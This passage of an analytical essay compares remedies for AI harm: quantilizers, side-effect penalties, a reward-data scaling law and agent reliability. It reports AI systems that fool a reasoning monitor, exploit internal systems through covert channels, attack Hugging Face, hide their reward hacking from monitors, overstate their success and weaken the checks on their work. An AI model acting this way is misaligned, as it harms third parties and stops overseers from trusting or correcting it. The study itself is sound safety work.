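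By the counterfactual test, Mythos 5's harm looks like harm from ignorance, since the model stopped once it could no longer doubt that the systems were real. But a system that gives a harm enough weight stops before it is certain. Let *p* be the model's probability that the systems are real, and let *H* be the weight it gives to harming them, with finishing the task worth 1. Carrying on scores 1 − *pH*, and stopping scores 0. A model that carries on when *p* is 0.8 and stops when *p* is 1 has an *H* between 1 and 1.25. With an *H* of 100, it would stop as soon as *p* passed 0.01.

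This calculation assumes that the model's statements and choices reflect a stable probability, which the evidence of biased reasoning puts in doubt. When Mythos 5 learned for certain that the systems were real, it may also have learned that they didn't contain the information it was looking for, which would have left it no reward for continuing. Even so, the model acknowledged possible harm and continued, so it almost certainly gave that harm too little weight. Omission here includes underweighting, so the harm was mostly omitted.

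Claude Opus 4.7's case looks more like ignorance. It correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about whether it had permission, and better information about permission changed its behaviour. It was also reckless, since it almost never checked. The internal research model falls between the two, because it stopped once after finding that the internet was real but might not have stopped again.

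The Mythos 5 case also shows a weakness in the distinction itself. The test assumes that a system's forecast can be corrected while its objective stays fixed, but in Mythos 5 the drive to finish the task seems to have shaped the forecast. Robot A would have gone round the vase if someone had corrected its estimate, whereas Mythos 5 often kept its conclusion when given better evidence. The bias also undermined a monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

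## Which remedy matters more as capability grows

According to Premise 4, correcting the objective matters more as systems become more capable. Developers can also improve a system's predictions, or limit how hard the system searches without changing the objective. Which remedy deserves priority depends on how large each kind of harm is and whether the remedy keeps working as the system improves.

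### Three remedies in one model

The statistical model allows a direct comparison of the remedies. Task value and harm again have a correlation of 0.5, and people would give up 3 units of task value to avoid 1 unit of harm. The table shows how much the system's choice is worth to them on average, where a random plan is worth 0. More capable systems compare more plans.

| System | 100 plans | 10,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
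|---|---|---|---|
| Omits harm, takes the top plan | −1.3 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Omits harm, picks at random from its top tenth | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Counts harm, forecasts it poorly | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Counts harm, forecasts it perfectly | 6.6 | 10.2 | 12.9 |

(All four systems know the task value exactly. The poor forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the part of the harm that task value doesn't reveal.)

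The first system does more damage the more plans it compares, which is consistent with Premise 2. Picking at random from the top tenth of plans stops the loss from growing but can't turn it into a gain, because in this example the extra harm always outweighs the extra task value. When the system counts the harm, the same search benefits people. Better forecasts of the harm then nearly double that benefit, but they don't help a system that ignores harm. The advantage of the last system over the first also grows, from about 8 units to about 15, so Premise 4 is true here.

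Better prediction can matter more than a corrected objective when people mind the harm less. Suppose they would give up only 0.25 units of task value to avoid 1 unit of harm, and the system compares 100 plans. If it predicts task value with an accuracy of 0.4, its choice is worth 0.88. Perfect predictions of task value raise that to 2.19, and then adding the harm to the objective raises it only to 2.26. A developer in this position should work on prediction.

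The table also assumes that somebody knows what to add to the objective and how much weight to give it. When nobody does, limiting the search may be the only remedy available.

### Limits on the search

The simplest limit is early stopping. Developers train against the proxy, regularly ask people to judge samples of the model's output, and halt training when those judgements stop improving. A KL budget instead caps how far the policy may move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Both methods rely on the starting policy being safe, and early stopping also needs judges who can tell when the output has got worse.

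Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter limit called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the need for one with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Designers need a source of ordinary plans, such as records of what human traders do. The system ranks those plans by its objective. Then, instead of taking the best one, it picks at random from the top fraction *q*, which the designers might set at 10% or 1%.

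A quantilizer can make a plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is among ordinary plans. If one in a million ordinary trading strategies would crash the market, a 1% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one of them, even if they all rank in the top 1%. A KL budget gives no such guarantee because it limits only the average change in probabilities, so a policy can make a rare exploit a thousand times as likely while its KL divergence stays tiny.

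The cap applies to good plans too. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 1% quantilizer picks it at most once in ten million attempts. On average it does about as well as a system that takes the best of 100 ordinary plans. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't weaken as the system gets better at ranking plans, but people give up most of what a more capable system could have offered. Marklund and colleagues likewise conclude that avoiding catastrophe with a fixed objective about outcomes requires limiting capability.

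The guarantee can fail in two ways. If the ordinary plans come from an advanced AI system instead of from people, the list may already contain many dangerous ones. The factor of 1/*q* also applies to each choice, so it compounds over a series of choices. A trader that quantilizes ten trades in a row at 10% could make one particular sequence of trades up to 10 billion times as likely. Designers therefore have to apply the method to whole plans.

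### A penalty for side effects

Another way to restrain a system is to charge it for disturbing things, including things its designers never listed. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse penalties of this kind. The best known compares each action with doing nothing, and asks how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

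score(a) = task reward − λ × average over the other goals of |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

Q(a) is the most reward the agent could still collect towards one of those goals after action *a*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose Robot B has four such goals, one of which is to have the vase on its shelf, worth 10. The direct route has a 0.4 chance of breaking the vase, so it lowers that goal's expected value from 10 to 6. The other three goals are unaffected, so the average change is 1. With λ at 2, the direct route scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the robot goes around, although nobody told it that the owner valued the vase. The formula also penalizes gains in ability, which discourages the robot from, say, collecting keys it doesn't need.

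The penalty depends on accurate predictions. If the robot puts the chance of breakage at 0.01, the average change is only 0.025, so the direct route scores 0.95 and the robot takes it. The penalty has turned harm that the objective left out into harm from ignorance, which better prediction can reduce.

But better abilities can also defeat the penalty. Suppose the robot learns to order a replacement vase, so breaking one lowers the value of that goal only from 10 to 9.5. The expected change, averaged over the four goals, falls to 0.05, and the direct route scores 0.9. The robot breaks an heirloom and replaces it with a copy. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it measures the robot's options, which are only a proxy for what the owner would miss.

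Turner and colleagues derive a penalty of similar form by assuming that people will eventually tell the agent its true objective. Until then, the agent should balance pursuing its best guess at the objective against keeping its options open. If people have a chance *c* of telling it at each step, the right weight for the penalty is c/(1 − c), which is 0.11 when *c* is 0.1 and 1 when *c* is 0.5. Turner and colleagues write that the weight grows as *c* falls, but their formula implies the opposite. If nobody will ever correct the agent, the weight is zero. They warn that an agent that values its own options may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it. They report that earlier versions of the penalty reduced side effects in small grid worlds and that one version, with a single extra goal, scaled to more complex environments.

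### Correcting the objective piece by piece

Developers can correct an objective by collecting more judgements from people, updating it as circumstances change, or having the system ask questions while it works, but each method usually corrects only part of it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that a proxy that merely leaves some terms out usually doesn't meet this definition.

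A partial correction can be worth making. If the designers of the content recommender add diversity to its proxy, the true total at the end of optimization rises from 14.1 to 17.3, although community well-being still falls to zero. But the remaining flaws may matter more as systems improve. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that as a model gets smarter during training, smaller and smaller holes in the grader will be enough to lead it to reward hack.

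How much developers gain from more judgements is now easier to estimate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a scaling law in September 2026 that combines the amount of preference data with the KL budget. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction *p* of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. People make *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, and a policy may then use the results as long as its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards is at most *K*. The gain in true reward over that starting policy satisfies

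gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. Raising the average of a normal distribution by *d* takes a KL divergence of at least d²/(2σ²), so a budget of *K* buys a gain of at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. Nobody has learned anything about the rest, so the policy can't do better than find the best of those 2*pM*. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula allows the policy to fall back on an answer that nobody compared.)

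With *p* at 0.1, the law gives these ceilings:

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain | KL budget beyond which the ceiling stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 |

A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling on the useful optimization budget by half. With a million comparisons, raising the budget above 12.2 adds nothing, and a real policy that keeps optimizing past that point may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

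Cheap computing makes large budgets easy to reach. Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a *K* of about 5.9, which is already more than 1,000 comparisons can support. Each doubling of the number of answers adds about 0.7 to *K*, so developers have to double the number of comparisons to keep up. This supports Premise 4, because once computing is cheap, the gain depends on how much developers know about what people want. But gaining that knowledge takes many more comparisons, and doubling the ceiling from 3.3σ to 6.5σ would take about 8 billion.

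The ceiling is also hard to reach. Aouad and colleagues show that policies can come within a constant factor of it by comparing every pair within one group of answers, which ranks the whole group. A million comparisons are enough to rank about 1,400 answers, of which about 140 are relevant to any one prompt. The best of 140 is typically about 2.6σ above average, roughly half the ceiling of 4.9σ.

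### How well the law fits, and what it leaves out

To test the law, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 chatbot prompts. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size, starting at 600 comparisons. They optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, either by picking the answer the proxy scored highest or by favouring high-scoring answers more gently. For each dataset size, they recorded the peak true reward.

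Those peaks followed a + b√(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, the R² was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.803 for a formula in √M and 0.571 for one in M. But a formula in log M reached 0.990, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise to the comparisons. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between M = 600 and M = 300,000. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Across all ten settings, its R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

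The researchers chose among answers that an existing model had written and didn't train any policies, so a trained policy that learns to write new kinds of answer could behave differently. The theory also treats answers as unrelated, while a real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones.

The law also assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance. For a single task, asking on the spot can take far fewer. Under the law's assumptions, ranking about ten relevant answers ahead of time takes 4,950 comparisons when *p* is 0.1, while a system that already has ten candidates can find the best with nine. But the advance comparisons serve every later prompt, so after about 550 tasks, comparing in advance takes fewer comparisons overall.

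For omitted harm, the law's most serious gap is that it covers only comparisons that reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. It estimates how much data developers need to learn what their judges notice. If the recommender's judges can't see how its choices affect community well-being, a million more comparisons won't make the reward model account for that effect.

Methods that look for uncertainty can also miss flaws in the objective. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gave less weight to rewards where several estimates of an action's value disagreed, or where simulated human raters did. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments. The method relies on rewards being most uncertain where they are most wrong, but raters who all overlook the same harm will agree with each other.

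### Whether reliability should come first

Some people accept that flawed objectives are dangerous but would still put reliability first. They argue that most of the harm AI agents do today comes from accidents, and that accidents will multiply as people give agents more work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. One of their measures, consistency, is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

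Over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models were better at estimating their own chance of success. They also broke fewer rules, and the most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The results come from two benchmarks with one agent design each, but they suggest that capability alone won't remove accidents as quickly as Premise 1 might lead people to expect.

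Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person checks its work but unacceptable as a replacement for that person. They add that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals its users don't share.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the study, had made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps, though they don't claim that accidents cause most present harm. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

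Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because organizations test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would soon be taken out of service. This kind of testing catches flaws that show up early, but it would have missed the one in Pan and colleagues' experiment, where traffic agents merged properly until their networks passed a certain size.

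Developers don't always stop training when they find a flaw. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes how OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months, until a crash revealed it in early July 2026. OpenAI withdrew the models' access, patched the weaknesses and went on training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face.

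Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is an exception to their argument about markets. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the manufacturer, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to society. These algorithms are a standard example of systems with a flawed objective. If harms that an objective omits are generally harder to trace than accidents, markets will correct accidents first.

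The two researchers would rather restrict what AI systems can do than depend on aligning them. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. These measures reduce both accidental harm and harm from a flawed objective. For example, a robot that can't enter a room can't break the vase inside, even if its objective is flawed or it predicts the effects of its actions poorly.

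### Who already pays for better prediction

The opposing view is that safety funding and researchers should go to work on the objective, where companies have less reason to spend. Companies will improve prediction with or without help from safety researchers, because customers want accurate systems. Even *The Hot Mess of AI*, which predicts failures that look like accidents, concludes that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important, because its experiments make the consistent pursuit of some other goal look less likely.

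Companies have strong reasons to want reliable products, even though progress on consistency has been slow. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Progress is probably slow because the problem is hard, in which case outside researchers might still help.

A stronger reply is that flawed objectives also cost companies money. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reward hacking makes models less usable and is a bottleneck in scaling up reinforcement learning, so developers have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of it. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research is probably a key to staying competitive. The low exploit rates of some recent models in Thaman's benchmark fit this account.

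These incentives apply to the hacking that customers notice. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks and reviewers catch 70% of the cheating. If training removes everything they catch, the reviewers will see no cheating and report that the problem is solved, but the agent will still cheat on 3% of tasks. The essay on deliberate reward hacking warns that companies may settle for this kind of quick fix.

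Rogero collects evidence that something like this happens. When Anthropic used human feedback to train a model that had learned to hack, the bad behaviour that came from the hacking disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Other researchers found that a model penalized in training whenever a monitor sees hacking in its written reasoning can learn to hide that reasoning and keep hacking. In a review of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of sessions, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes a similar pattern. Based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it reports that the models' output on very hard tasks was often extremely misleading.

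Commercial pressure is also weak when someone other than the customer bears the harm, as Hugging Face did, and when customers like the product that harms them, as users of a recommender may. Rogero concluded that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. If so, reviewers will spot a smaller share of the hacks unless they improve too. The case for spending safety money on the objective is therefore strongest for harms that customers can't see or don't bear. But such work could also speed up AI progress by removing a bottleneck in training, as the essay on deliberate reward hacking points out.

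### When each remedy is the binding one

A remedy matters most when strengthening the other two would change little. Better prediction matters most when the objective already gives the important harms roughly the right weight but the system still causes them. Driving is the clearest example. If the system's errors are erratic, it needs greater consistency instead.

Correcting the objective becomes the limiting factor when more of what it rewards means less of what it omits, and people mind that loss more than they value the gain. In the scaling law, the data become the limiting factor once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*). More judgements help in these cases only if the judges can recognize the harm.

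If the people judging a system's behavior can't recognize the harm, or would find out only after irreversible damage, limiting what the system can do matters more than collecting more data from them. That data would repeat their blind spot, and better prediction would help the system find plans that exploit it. The limit has to leave the system useful, which is realistic for routine work with plenty of safe precedents. It is much less realistic for a system built to find a cure nobody has thought of, and its developers will be under pressure to loosen the limit.

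As systems grow more capable, their search becomes more efficient, which makes gaps in the objective matter more, as Premise 4 implies. But their work also gets harder to check, so judges miss more of the harm, and the priority shifts from correcting the objective to limiting the system. AI tools could reverse some of that shift by helping the judges. In Marklund and colleagues' energy grid example, a second system might show the engineers that the coding agent had loosened a safety threshold.
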